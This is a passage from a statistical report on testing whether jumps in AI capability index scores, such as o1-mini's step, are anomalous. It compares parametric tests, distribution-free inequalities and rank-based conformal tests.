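If every step has about the same measurement error, the analyst can use the observed standard deviation of the baseline as it is. It already includes the error, and adding more would count it twice. If the new step has a different measurement error, the analyst should replace the old measurement variance with the new one:

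variance for the test = variance of baseline steps − their average measurement variance + measurement variance of the new step

If the subtraction gives a negative number, the analyst should treat it as zero before adding the last term. The measurement variance of a step is the squared standard error of the difference, accounting for pairing and clusters.

Measurement error can matter a lot when the baseline looks very regular. The four ECI steps before o1-mini have a standard deviation of 0.24 points. Suppose the standard error was 0.2 points for each of those steps and 1 point for o1-mini's, which is plausible given how wide the intervals around ECI scores are. The variance for the test would be 0.24² − 0.2² + 1², or about 1.02. O1-mini's step would then be about 5.5 standard deviations above the baseline average instead of 23.

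The rule handles only random error. If the harness or scoring rule is in doubt, the analyst should repeat the later tests under each reasonable choice and report all the results. Neighbouring steps also share an error, because a record that is 1 point too high makes the step before it 1 point too large and the step after it 1 point too small, so tests that assume independent steps are only approximate.

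A step that passes these checks is probably real, but its size may still be ordinary. If each of the last five records had also added 6 points, with the same pattern of disagreements, McNemar's test would have given a z of about 3.6 every time.

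## Testing one step with an assumed distribution

One way to measure a step is by the number of years of earlier progress it contains. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* applies this measure to the history of technology. The researchers choose a stretch of past data that looks like one steady trend, usually linear or exponential. They calculate the average rate of progress between its first and last points, rather than fitting a line through all of them. They then calculate how long the new step would have taken at that rate, and subtract the time that actually passed:

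discontinuity in years = step / past rate − years since the previous record

For example, suppose the record was 600 units five years ago, progress had been 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once does not count as a discontinuity.

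The 6.6-point step to o1-mini equals 2.0 years of progress at the earlier pace of 3.3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It came 0.23 years after the previous record, so the discontinuity is about 1.8 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the past rate, and large if it equals at least 100. o1-mini would have needed a step of about 34 points to count as moderate, which is nearly as much as the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

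Such jumps do happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) has the full results for 38 technological trends, 20 of which contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 in the summary.) There were 88 discontinuities in total, 39 of them large. The researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a discontinuity of ten years.

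A researcher also labeled a discontinuity robust if they judged it a clear departure from an established trend. Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities were robust, including 14 large ones. Nuclear weapons easily qualified, with a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. Book production jumped by more than a century of progress after the invention of the printing press, but this was not counted as robust. The data were noisy and had one point every 50 or 100 years, so Grace did not find it very surprising that a point would sometimes be a century ahead of the trend.

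The number of years doesn't reflect this difference, because it depends only on the average rate of past progress and not on the scatter around it. AI Impacts left the scatter to a researcher's judgement, but an analyst who assumes a distribution can include it in the test.

### Adding the scatter

Suppose ordinary steps are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the analyst knew μ and σ, the threshold at a 5% false-alarm rate would be μ + 1.645σ. In practice, the analyst has only n earlier steps, with average x̄ and standard deviation s.

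The new step differs from μ by chance, with variance σ². The average x̄ also differs from μ by chance, with variance σ²/n, because averaging n independent values divides their variance by n. These two errors are independent, so their variances add up:

variance of (new step − x̄) = σ² + σ²/n = σ²(1 + 1/n)

The analyst then replaces the unknown σ with s and divides the difference by its estimated standard deviation:

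t = (new step − x̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

Since s is itself an estimate, this ratio follows Student's t distribution instead of the normal one. The t distribution has fatter tails, especially when there are few degrees of freedom, which here number n − 1. The threshold for a new step is:

threshold = x̄ + t\* × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here t\* is the value that the t distribution exceeds with a probability equal to the false-alarm rate. Adding and subtracting the second term gives a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next step with a chosen probability.

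The four steps before o1-mini were 1.1, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.2 points, with an average of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.238. The test therefore gives:

t = (6.6 − 1.05) / (0.238 × √1.25) ≈ 21

With 3 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0001, the 1 in 10,000 figure from the start of the report. The thresholds are 1.7 points at a 5% false-alarm rate, 2.3 at 1% and 3.8 at 0.1%.

Allowing for the uncertainty in s greatly increases the p-value. If the true standard deviation were known to be 0.238, the normal distribution would give a p-value of about 1 in 10⁹⁶. Four steps are too few to justify such a small p-value, because they might happen to be much more alike than steps usually are. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the threshold falls from 7.7 standard deviations above the average with two earlier steps to 2.6 with four and 1.8 with fifteen.

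The p-value of 0.0001 still depends on the assumptions that the steps are independent and normally distributed with constant variance, and that the analyst has used the right trend.

### Choosing the trend

The assumed shape of the trend can matter more than anything else in the calculation. The Great Eastern, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts compared it with the growth of British warships and found a discontinuity of around 400 years, assuming linear or exponential progress. But a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a particular date, fitted the warship sizes better. With that curve, the discontinuity is 11 or 13 years.

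An analyst can also test a score against a line fitted to earlier scores and their dates. If d is the release date of the new model, d̄ is the average date in the baseline and ŷ is the line's prediction for d, the threshold is:

threshold = ŷ + t\* × s × √(1 + 1/n + (d − d̄)² / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

In this formula, n is the number of earlier scores, and s measures their scatter around the line. The test has n − 2 degrees of freedom because the analyst estimated both a slope and an intercept. The last term under the square root accounts for uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the new date is from the middle of the data.

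A line fitted to the five records from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises 2.7 points a year and predicts a score of 129.4 on o1-mini's release date. o1-mini scored 136.6, which gives a t-statistic of 5.5 and a p-value of about 0.006. This is still strong evidence against the null model, but the p-value is about 50 times as large as before.

However, the line appears to be wrong. Its prediction for September 2024 is lower than the 130.0 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored in June. The first and last scores in the baseline are above the line and the middle ones are mostly below it, which suggests an upward curve. GPT-4's early date also gives it a lot of influence over the slope.

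Epoch AI publishes prediction intervals of this kind for the ECI. It fits separate lines to record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models. It repeats each fit on its 500 resampled versions of the index, adds scatter from a t distribution each time, and combines the results. The resulting intervals include measurement error in the scores, which the simple formula doesn't treat separately.

For non-reasoning models, Epoch's 90% interval for scores at o1-mini's release date runs from about 127.3 to 137.7. o1-mini's score of 136.6 is inside it, so it would not count as anomalous in a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. But nobody could have calculated this interval in September 2024, because the line is fitted to non-reasoning models released up to February 2025. The later models raised the slope to about 6 points a year. The interval is useful for comparing o1-mini with the whole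 history of non-reasoning models, but the question here is whether its score was surprising given earlier progress.

### Fixed trend or random walk

Fitting a line means assuming that progress follows a fixed trend with scores scattered around it, so a model that scores 5 points above the line doesn't change the forecast for later models. In a random walk with drift, each score is the previous score plus an average amount of progress and a random shock, so a model that scores 5 points higher than expected raises every later forecast by 5 points.

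A random walk suits a frontier better than a fixed trend because it forecasts from the current record. After o1-mini, the record was 136.6 and could not fall, yet the fixed trend through the five earlier records predicts only 130.1 for o1's release date. A random walk with the old average rate predicts about 137.5. o1 scored 142.7, so both forecasts were too low, but the fixed trend's error was more than twice as large.

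Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the random walk also forecast technology costs more accurately on average than a fixed trend, especially over short periods. They used the logarithms of yearly costs for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. From various dates in the past, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, estimating the rate of progress from the five most recent yearly changes at each date.

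In a random walk, uncertainty accumulates. If K is the standard deviation of one period's change and the analyst estimates the drift from m past changes, the error in a forecast τ periods ahead has this variance:

variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks over the forecast horizon, and the second from error in the estimated drift. One period ahead, the variance is K²(1 + 1/m), the same as in the test of o1-mini's step, so that test already treats progress as a random walk in which each new record counts as one period, however long it took.

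The analyst can instead measure periods in calendar time. Both the average size of a step and its variance are then proportional to the gap since the previous record. To estimate the variance per day, the analyst takes the difference between each earlier step and the progress expected over its gap, squares it, and divides by the number of days in the gap. The analyst then adds up the results and divides by n − 1. In the formula, τ becomes the gap before the new record and m the total length of the baseline, here 464 days.

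Over the 84 days before o1-mini, this model predicts 0.8 points of progress, with a forecast-error standard deviation of 1.4. The 6.6-point step gives a t-statistic of 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.012. If the same step had come after a gap as long as the one following GPT-4, the p-value would have been about 0.2, while the version that counts records would still have given 0.0001.

Calendar time is the natural choice if developers make steady progress and release it whenever they are ready. The data before o1-mini don't fit this assumption very well. The model predicts a rise of 3.2 points over the 352 days after GPT-4, but the record rose by only 1.1, and the next three steps were all larger than predicted. These errors raise the estimated variance, which is why o1-mini looks less surprising.

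### A skewed distribution

A normal distribution can't be exactly right for the steps between records, because a new record can't be lower than the old one. The 15 steps before GPT-5.5 Pro average 2.14 points, with a standard deviation of 1.83. A normal distribution with those values would make 12% of steps negative. The real steps also have a long upper tail. Across all 16, the mean is 2.2 points and the median is 1.65.

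A lognormal distribution excludes negative steps and has a long upper tail. It assumes that the logarithms of the steps are normally distributed, so a step of at least twice the median is as probable as a step of at most half the median. To adapt the test, the analyst takes the logarithm of every step and uses the same formula.

For o1-mini, t falls from 21 to 6.4 and the p-value rises to about 0.004. The lognormal distribution seems more reasonable than the normal, but four steps are too few to show which is right. They contain almost no information about how often a step of 6 points should occur, so the p-value depends on how the assumed distribution extends beyond the data.

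Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails in their forecast errors, which gives some support to assuming that shocks are normally distributed. But their yearly figures were often averages over the year, which can smooth out sudden changes. The technologies they studied also weren't chosen for containing jumps, unlike the trends in the AI Impacts project. A later section covers how much the threshold would change if the tails were heavier.

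The four null models give these results for the same September 2024 step:

| Null model | Expected step | Threshold at 5% | p-value of the 6.6-point step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal steps between records | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.0001 |
| Lognormal steps between records | 1.0 (median) | 2.0 | 0.004 |
| Fixed line through the scores | −0.6 | 2.5 | 0.006 |
| Random walk in calendar time | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.012 |

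The step is anomalous under all four at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% it is not anomalous under the random walk in calendar time. The p-values differ by a factor of 100, so the conclusion that the step was unusually large is much more secure than any estimate of how improbable it was. Revising the data also changes the p-values. With the scores from the September 2026 edition of the index, the p-value in the first row is 0.0006.

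### Independence and constant variance

If steps are positively autocorrelated, a large step tends to be followed by another, so the second is less surprising than the test implies. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence of positive autocorrelation in technology costs. Some of that autocorrelation may be artificial, because averaging a random walk over each year makes neighbouring changes correlated even when the underlying shocks are independent.

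The usual check is the correlation between each step and the next. Across the 16 ECI steps, this autocorrelation is 0.34, but almost all of it comes from the two large steps of late 2024 being next to each other. With so few steps, a value this large could easily arise by chance. Measurement error lowers the autocorrelation, because an overestimated record makes the step before it look larger and the step after it look smaller, and an underestimated record does the reverse.

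Constant variance is more doubtful. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had more variable improvement. They compared different technologies rather than different periods of one technology, but variance could also rise when progress in a single field speeds up. A threshold based on a slow period would then be too low.

The ECI shows some sign of this. The four steps before o1-mini have a standard deviation of 0.24 points, while the ten steps after o1 have a standard deviation of 0.90. In hindsight, an analyst can retest o1-mini's step using the mean of the four earlier steps and the standard deviation of the ten later ones. The t statistic falls from 21 to 5.5, but the p-value rises only to about 0.0002, partly because ten steps give a more reliable estimate of the standard deviation, with 9 degrees of freedom instead of 3. The unusually regular baseline is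 therefore not the only reason o1-mini's step looks extreme.

### Choosing the baseline

The result for a new step also depends on which earlier steps the analyst includes. Three months after o1-mini, o1 raised the record by another 6.1 points. Compared with the four steps before o1-mini, o1's step has a p-value of about 0.0002. If the baseline also includes o1-mini's step, the p-value is 0.11. The two steps are nearly the same size, so including o1-mini's raises the baseline's average and standard deviation enough to make o1's look ordinary.

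Statisticians call this masking, because an old anomaly in the baseline hides a new one. Grace had a similar problem with the Egyptian pyramids. According to the project's data, the record height for structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 to 13 metres, and then the Pyramid of Djoser reached 62.5 metres. The next record, the Meidum Pyramid, also counted as a large discontinuity, but Grace judged that this discontinuity was not robust because the trend to expect after Djoser was unclear.

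Masking can last for a long time. GPT-5.5 Pro, the last model in the series, raised the record by 3.4 points in April 2026. This is the largest step since o1, but whether it is anomalous depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Average | Standard deviation | Threshold at 5% | p-value of the 3.4-point step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 earlier steps | 2.14 | 1.83 | 5.5 | 0.26 |
| The same, without the two largest | 1.49 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.01 |
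| The 9 steps since o1 | 1.69 | 0.76 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| The 4 steps before o1-mini | 1.05 | 0.24 | 1.7 | 0.002 |

The oldest baseline is hard to defend. Eight of the twelve steps from o1-mini onwards exceed its threshold of 1.7 points, so it no longer describes ordinary progress. The other three are all reasonable, but they test different things. The full baseline tests whether the step is unusual for the period since GPT-4, including the arrival of reasoning models, while the baseline since o1 tests whether it is unusual for recent progress.

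Leaving out the two largest steps is riskier, because removing steps for being large makes progress look less variable than it is. If all 15 earlier steps and the new one came from the same normal distribution, and the analyst always removed the two largest earlier steps before calculating the threshold, the false-alarm rate would be roughly 10% instead of the nominal 5%. The p-value of 0.01 therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is, unless there is an independent reason to exclude those steps.

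Choosing a baseline by date avoids that bias, but an analyst can still pick a starting date that gives the desired answer. As a rule of thumb, AI Impacts keeps the old trend after a single discontinuity but generally treats the faster progress as a new trend after two in a row. An analyst who fixes a rule like this before seeing the new score has less freedom to choose a convenient baseline.

Another option is to keep every step and use statistics that a few large values can't affect much. The median of the 15 earlier steps is 1.3 points. Half of the steps are within 0.7 points of it, and multiplying this distance by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the steps are normally distributed. On this scale, the 3.4-point step is 2.0 standard deviations above the median. With the ordinary average and standard deviation, it is 0.7 standard deviations above the average of all 15 steps,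 or 2.7 with the two largest removed. The median-based result is between those two, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which earlier steps were anomalies.

Using a fitted line can also change the result, because it tests the level a model reached instead of the size of its step. In Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro is 1.6 points above the line for reasoning models, well inside the 90% interval. This line was fitted with GPT-5.5 Pro and a later model included, so it isn't a fair test of whether the score was surprising in April. But it shows that a fairly large step can still leave the frontier close to its long-run trend.

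The case for excluding the steps of o1-mini and o1 would be stronger if they were a different kind of progress. Both steps came with the first reasoning models, while GPT-5.5 Pro was a later reasoning model. An analyst who accepts this explanation is assuming a mixture of frequent small steps and rare large ones instead of a single normal distribution. That mixture has its own threshold, which depends on how often the large steps occur.

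## Testing one step without assuming a distribution

Sixteen steps are too few to tell whether ordinary progress follows a bell curve, a skewed curve or a mixture of small steps and rare large ones. An analyst who doesn't want to assume one of these shapes can use a threshold that is valid for all of them. This threshold has to be high enough for the least favourable shape, so a step that falls short of it may still be anomalous.

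### Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities

Suppose ordinary steps have a known mean μ and standard deviation σ, but their distribution could have any shape. The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of the steps lie at least k standard deviations from the mean, those steps alone contribute at least p × k²σ² to this average. The other steps contribute zero or more, so pk²σ² can't exceed σ². Dividing by k²σ² gives Chebyshev's inequality:

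P(|step − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

Bienaymé published this result in 1853, and Chebyshev found it independently in 1867 (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022, *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*). At three standard deviations the bound is 11%, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution.

Chebyshev's inequality counts unusually small steps as well as large ones, while a test for a jump needs only the large ones. The one-sided version, which Cantelli published in 1928, follows from the same argument. The argument works for distances from any point, not just from the mean, so the analyst can choose the point σ/k below the mean. Moving the point adds the square of the move to the average squared distance, which becomes σ² + σ²/k². A step that is kσ above the mean is σ(k + 1/k) above the new point. The bound is the average squared distance divided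 by the square of that distance:

P(step ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ σ²(1 + 1/k²) / (σ²(k + 1/k)²) = 1/(1 + k²)

For a 5% false-alarm rate, 1 + k² must equal 20, so k is 4.36. The running ECI series has a mean step of 2.22 points and a standard deviation of 1.80, so the threshold is 10.1 points.

Nobody can improve on Cantelli's bound without further assumptions, because at least one distribution reaches it. With these numbers, 95% of records in that distribution each add 1.8 points and the other 5% each add 10.1. The mean is 2.22, the standard deviation is 1.80, and one ordinary step in twenty reaches the threshold. For any lower threshold, there is a similar distribution with the same mean and standard deviation in which ordinary steps reach it more than 5% of the time.

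Knowing that steps between records can't be negative doesn't lower the threshold, because the worst-case distribution has no negative steps either. A more serious objection is that this distribution has steps of only two sizes, which is absurd as a description of progress. *Tight tail probability bounds for distribution-free decision making* (2022) reports the same criticism of Chebyshev's inequality, that only pathological distributions reach the bound. It offers alternatives for quantities with known upper and lower limits, but nobody knows an upper limit for a step in AI capability. Assuming a general shape for the distribution is easier to defend than assuming such a limit.

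### What a single peak buys

A distribution is unimodal if its density rises to one peak and then falls. The normal and lognormal distributions are unimodal, but Cantelli's worst case isn't, because it has some probability at 10.1 points and none between 1.8 and 10.1.

A unimodal distribution can't have an isolated lump far from its peak. Khintchine showed in 1938 that every unimodal distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions, each extending from the peak out to some distance. Any of these that reaches past a distant threshold also puts probability on the whole range between the peak and the threshold.

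The cost of doing this is easiest to calculate for distances from the peak. Suppose the average squared distance from the peak is 1. Put a share w of the probability in one slab that extends from the peak to a distance c, and leave the rest at the peak. The average squared distance within the slab is c²/3, so w must be 3/c². The part of the slab beyond a threshold at distance k is 1 − k/c, which gives:

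P(distance ≥ k) = (3/c²)(1 − k/c)

This is largest when c is 1.5k, where it equals 4/(9k²). Chebyshev's worst case puts a probability of 1/k² exactly at the threshold. The slab can hold 4/3 times as much, because most of it lies closer to the peak and adds less to the variance. Only a third of the slab is beyond the threshold, so the probability there is 4/3 × 1/3 = 4/9 of Chebyshev's. Ion and colleagues prove that mixing slabs of different lengths can't raise this maximum.

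Gauss proved this bound in the 1820s, about three decades before Bienaymé's paper. It applies to distances from the peak, and analysts usually have a better estimate of the mean. Vysochanskij and Petunin showed in 1980 that the factor 4/9 also holds for distances from the mean, as long as k is large enough:

P(|step − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 4/(9k²) for k ≥ √(8/3) ≈ 1.63

For smaller k the bound is 4/(3k²) − 1/3, capped at 1. Pukelsheim (1994), in *The Three Sigma Rule*, proves the bound using only calculus, then uses it to justify a common rule of thumb that for any unimodal distribution, the probability of being at least three standard deviations from the mean is at most 4/81, just under 5%.

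The Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality also holds for distances from any other point, so moving the point to σ/k below the mean works here too. It gives the one-sided form:

P(step ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 4/(9(1 + k²)) for k ≥ √(5/3) ≈ 1.29

Mercadier and Strobel derived this version in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (2021) to bound the risk of large losses. For smaller k the bound is (3 − k²)/(3(1 + k²)). Both 4/9 formulas apply when the bound is 1/6 or less, which covers every false-alarm rate an analyst is likely to choose.

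The worst case is still strange, but less so than before. At the 5% level, 85% of records add exactly 1.6 points, and the other 15% add amounts spread evenly between 1.6 and 10.1 points. A third of that 15%, or 5% of all records, are above the threshold, which is now 7.3 points instead of 10.1.

### Thresholds for the next step

These are the thresholds for the next record after GPT-5.5 Pro, if the mean of 2.22 and the standard deviation of 1.80 are exactly right:

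| Assumed shape | k at 5% | Threshold at 5% | k at 1% | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 5.2 | 2.33 | 6.4 |
| Any with one peak | 2.81 | 7.3 | 6.59 | 14.1 |
| Any at all (Cantelli) | 4.36 | 10.1 | 9.95 | 20.1 |

The steps to o1-mini (6.6 points) and o1 (6.1 points) are above the normal threshold at 5%. No step in the series reaches either of the other two thresholds.

The choice of shape matters much more at the stricter false-alarm rate. Moving from 5% to 1% raises the normal threshold by 1.2 points and Cantelli's by 10. The tail of a normal distribution thins so quickly that a small increase in k cuts the probability by a factor of five. The other two bounds shrink only with the square of k, so k has to more than double to achieve the same cut.

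A threshold of 20.1 points is too high to be of much use, because a single jump that large would be obvious without a test. The frontier took more than thirteen months and six records to rise that far, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The single-peak threshold of 7.3 points at the 5% level is more practical because it is only slightly above the largest step so far. But it's doubtful that the steps have a single peak, and the next section covers what happens to the threshold if they don't.

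### When the mean and standard deviation are estimates

The table uses 1.80 as the true standard deviation, but 1.80 is an estimate that depends heavily on two steps, o1-mini and o1, which account for 71% of the total squared distance from the mean. Without them, Cantelli's 5% threshold would be 5.3 points instead of 10.1.

Cantelli's inequality can give badly wrong results when the mean and standard deviation are estimated from data. In the world where 95% of records add 1.8 points and 5% add 10.1, there is a 44% chance that the first sixteen steps are all 1.8. An analyst who saw only those steps would calculate a standard deviation of zero and conclude that any larger step was impossible, even though one step in twenty adds 10.1 points. A short history can easily miss the rare large steps, which make up most of the variance here.

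The Saw–Yang–Mo inequality is a version of Chebyshev's inequality for a mean and standard deviation estimated from n earlier steps. To derive it, the analyst pools the new step with the earlier ones and adds up the squared distances of all n + 1 steps from their mean. If the new step accounts for 30% of this total, at most three steps can have a share that large, because four would add up to more than 100%. When the steps are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the newest, so the probability that the newest has a share of at least 30% is at most 3/(n + 1).

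The share depends only on n and on the t statistic from the previous section:

share = nt² / ((n + 1)(n − 1 + t²))

Dividing 1 by this share and rounding down gives the largest number of steps that can have it. In a slightly simplified form, the inequality is:

P(|t| ≥ k) ≤ ⌊(n + 1)(n − 1 + k²) / (nk²)⌋ / (n + 1)

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and the bound is capped at 1. Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, extend the result to several measurements at once. They show that their bound approaches the ordinary Chebyshev bound as the sample grows.

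With sixteen earlier steps, the two bounds start out close together and then separate:

| k | Chebyshev, mean and standard deviation known | Saw–Yang–Mo, estimated from 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.059 |

Chebyshev's bound keeps falling as k grows, but the Saw–Yang–Mo bound stops at 1/(n + 1) once k exceeds √(n + 1), because by then the new step accounts for more than half of the total. At most one of the n + 1 steps can account for that much, but it is always possible that one does, and that step has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the newest.

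o1-mini's step accounts for 79% of the total squared distance among the first five steps. The largest share that any one of five values can have is 80%, so even a step of a million points would hardly have increased it. The bound is 1/5.

### The rank test

If the analyst has the individual steps and not just their mean and standard deviation, there is a simpler test. It compares the new step with each earlier one and counts how many were at least as large:

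p-value = (1 + number of earlier steps at least as large) / (n + 1)

The proof assumes only exchangeability. Suppose that all n + 1 steps, including the newest, differ in size. Given their sizes, all (n + 1)! orders are equally probable. Any particular size comes last in n! of those orders, so it belongs to the newest step with probability n!/(n + 1)!, or 1/(n + 1). The newest step is therefore among the j largest with probability j/(n + 1). Its p-value is j/(n + 1) or less exactly when it is among those j. So an ordinary step gets a p-value of 0.1 or less at most 10% of the time, and the same holds for every other false-alarm rate.

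When two steps are equal, the test counts the earlier one as at least as large. This can raise the p-value but never lower it, so the false-alarm rate stays within its limit. The rounded scores in the ECI series include three tied steps of 1.2 points.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new step itself. Without it, a new step larger than all the earlier ones would have a p-value of zero, which would mean that ordinary progress could never produce it. But with four earlier steps, about one ordinary new step in five would be the largest so far.

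*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves the same result and bases a large family of methods on it. Conformal prediction uses the rank test to produce a range for a future value, containing every value the test would not reject. For a one-sided test of steps, the threshold is the m-th smallest earlier step, where m is n + 1 times one minus the false-alarm rate, rounded up to a whole number.

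For the next ECI record, with 16 earlier steps, the threshold is 3.4 points at a 20% false-alarm rate and 6.6 points at 10%. At 5%, m is 17, but there are only 16 earlier steps, so the threshold is infinite.

GPT-5.5 Pro's step of 3.4 points was smaller than two of the 15 before it, those of o1-mini and o1, so its rank-test p-value is 3/16, or 0.19. The t-test with the same baseline gave 0.26. When the baseline is only the nine steps since o1, GPT-5.5 Pro's step is larger than all of them, and the p-value is 0.10, compared with 0.03 for the t-test. Large steps in the baseline affect the rank test less than the t-test, because the rank test counts how many steps are larger and ignores how much larger they are.

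For a step above the average, the rank test's p-value is never larger than the Saw–Yang–Mo bound. Every step at least as large as the new one is also at least as far from the pooled mean, so the rank test counts no more steps than the inequality allows for. In the ECI series, any new step above 6.6 points has a rank-test p-value of 0.059, but the step would need to be about 9.9 points for the Saw–Yang–Mo bound to be that low. The inequality is mainly useful when a source publishes the average, the standard deviation and the number of steps, but not the steps themselves.

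### The limit at 1/(n + 1)

Neither the rank test nor the Saw–Yang–Mo inequality can produce a p-value below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier steps. For o1-mini, which had four earlier steps, the limit is 0.20. For the next record in the series it is 1/17, or 0.059, so no step, however large, could count as anomalous at a 5% false-alarm rate. Testing at 5% requires at least 19 earlier steps, and testing at 1% requires at least 99. At its average pace of about five records a year, the series would reach 99 steps in the early 2040s.

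Once a step is larger than all the earlier ones, its size no longer affects the p-value. The largest of the four steps before o1-mini was 1.2 points, so a step of 1.3 or 66 points would have had the same p-value of 0.20 as the actual step of 6.6. That is the lowest p-value the test can give with four earlier steps, so the result doesn't show that o1-mini's step was ordinary.

The t-test gave the same step a p-value of 0.0001. The difference comes from what each test takes for granted about the shape of the distribution and its standard deviation:

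| Assumed shape | Standard deviation known to be 0.238 | Standard deviation estimated from four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | about 10⁻⁹⁶ | 0.0001 |
| Any at all | 0.002 or less | 0.20 |

With four earlier steps, we could call the new step anomalous at a 1% false-alarm rate if we knew either the shape of the distribution or its standard deviation, but not if we knew neither. People who find the 0.20 hard to believe probably know something from outside the series, such as how much other benchmarks or technologies usually move in one step. That knowledge can be a good reason not to treat 0.20 as final, but it isn't a reason to think that ordinary steps follow a bell curve.

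A more sophisticated test of the same kind wouldn't help. If the five steps were 0.7, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 6.6 points in random order, the 6.6 would come last one time in five. Any test that classifies the 6.6-point step as anomalous regardless of the order of the earlier steps would therefore give a false alarm at least 20% of the time.

The limit applies to testing one new step at a time, and testing several together can give a probability below it. When o1 followed o1-mini, the two newest of six steps were also the two largest. There are 15 ways to choose two steps out of six, so the probability of this is 1/15, or 0.067, if the steps are exchangeable. Gemini 2.5 Pro then added 2.2 points, more than any of the first four steps. The probability that the three newest of seven steps are the three largest is 1/35, or 0.029, under the same assumption.

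Those figures are valid only if the analyst decided in advance how many steps to compare. Even then, they are evidence that steps had generally become larger after September 2024, not that any one step stood out.

### What "distribution-free" still assumes

Chebyshev's, Cantelli's and the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequalities all require a finite variance. Some distributions have tails so heavy that the variance is infinite, and then no multiple of σ gives a valid threshold. An analyst may not be able to tell this from the data, because the standard deviation of any sixteen steps is finite. The rank test and the Saw–Yang–Mo inequality still hold when the variance is infinite, because their proofs assume only exchangeability.

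The test also assumes that the new step comes from a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the old steps. Suppose the mean has risen to 4 points while the standard deviation is still 1.80. The threshold of 10.1 points is then only 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and Cantelli's inequality limits the false-alarm rate to 8% instead of 5%.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Draws from a bag without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what is left in the bag. Steps can also be exchangeable if they all depend on the same unknown pace of progress, so that one large step is a sign that the others will be large too. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) traces both rank tests and conformal prediction to this property, which lets them keep their error rates in small samples without assuming anything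 about the distribution's shape.

Shafer and Vovk (2007) point out in *A tutorial on conformal prediction* that exchangeability requires every step to have the same distribution. A trend in the size of steps violates this. If each step were slightly larger than the one before, every new step would be the largest so far, and the rank test would classify every step after the first 19 as anomalous at the 5% level.

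A mild trend in noisy data raises the false-alarm rate less. Suppose steps have a standard deviation of 1.8 points and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has one peak and a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. If the average step rises by 0.1 points with every record, the newest of 20 steps is the largest about 9% of the time, almost twice the intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

Unequal gaps between records are a subtler problem. If long and short gaps come in random order, and each step depends only on its own gap, the steps are still exchangeable and the test has the right false-alarm rate on average. But larger steps are expected after unusually long gaps, so the false-alarm rate is higher than average in those cases. Ranking records by rate of progress instead of step size may help, though rates measured over short gaps are unreliable. Of the first five records, o1-mini has both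 the largest step and the highest rate of progress, so its p-value is 0.20 either way.

Accelerating progress can break exchangeability without any single step being anomalous. If the pace doubles permanently and developers release models as often as before, steps after the change will tend to be about twice as large as those in the baseline. The rank test may then correctly reject the null model, because the steps aren't exchangeable, but the analyst may still be wrong to call the latest step a one-off jump. If the pace doubles and records also arrive twice as often, the steps stay about the same size, and no test of step sizes will detect the acceleration.

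One remedy is to rank the errors of a forecast instead of the steps themselves. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, the analyst fits a model to half of the data, measures its errors on the other half, and ranks the error for the new point among them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the false-alarm rate is correct even if the model fits very badly, provided the data points are exchangeable. Data with a trend aren't exchangeable, so the test depends on the model removing the trend well enough to leave roughly exchangeable errors. Splitting the data also raises the smallest possible p-value. With sixteen steps, it leaves only eight errors to rank, and the minimum rises from 0.059 to 0.11.

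An analyst can also test exchangeability directly with a permutation test. The analyst chooses a statistic that would be large if exchangeability failed in a particular way, then calculates how often randomly shuffled data produce a value at least as large. To test for an upward trend, the statistic can be the number of pairs of steps in which the later step is larger. In the 16 ECI steps, the later step is larger in 66 pairs and smaller in 49, with 5 ties. Roughly a quarter of random orders produce at least 66 such pairs, so there is no clear evidence of a steady trend in step size. With only 16 steps, the test could easily miss a moderate trend. It is also poorly suited to detecting a short cluster of large steps in the middle of the series, such as the one in late 2024.

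## How heavy tails and multiple modes move the threshold

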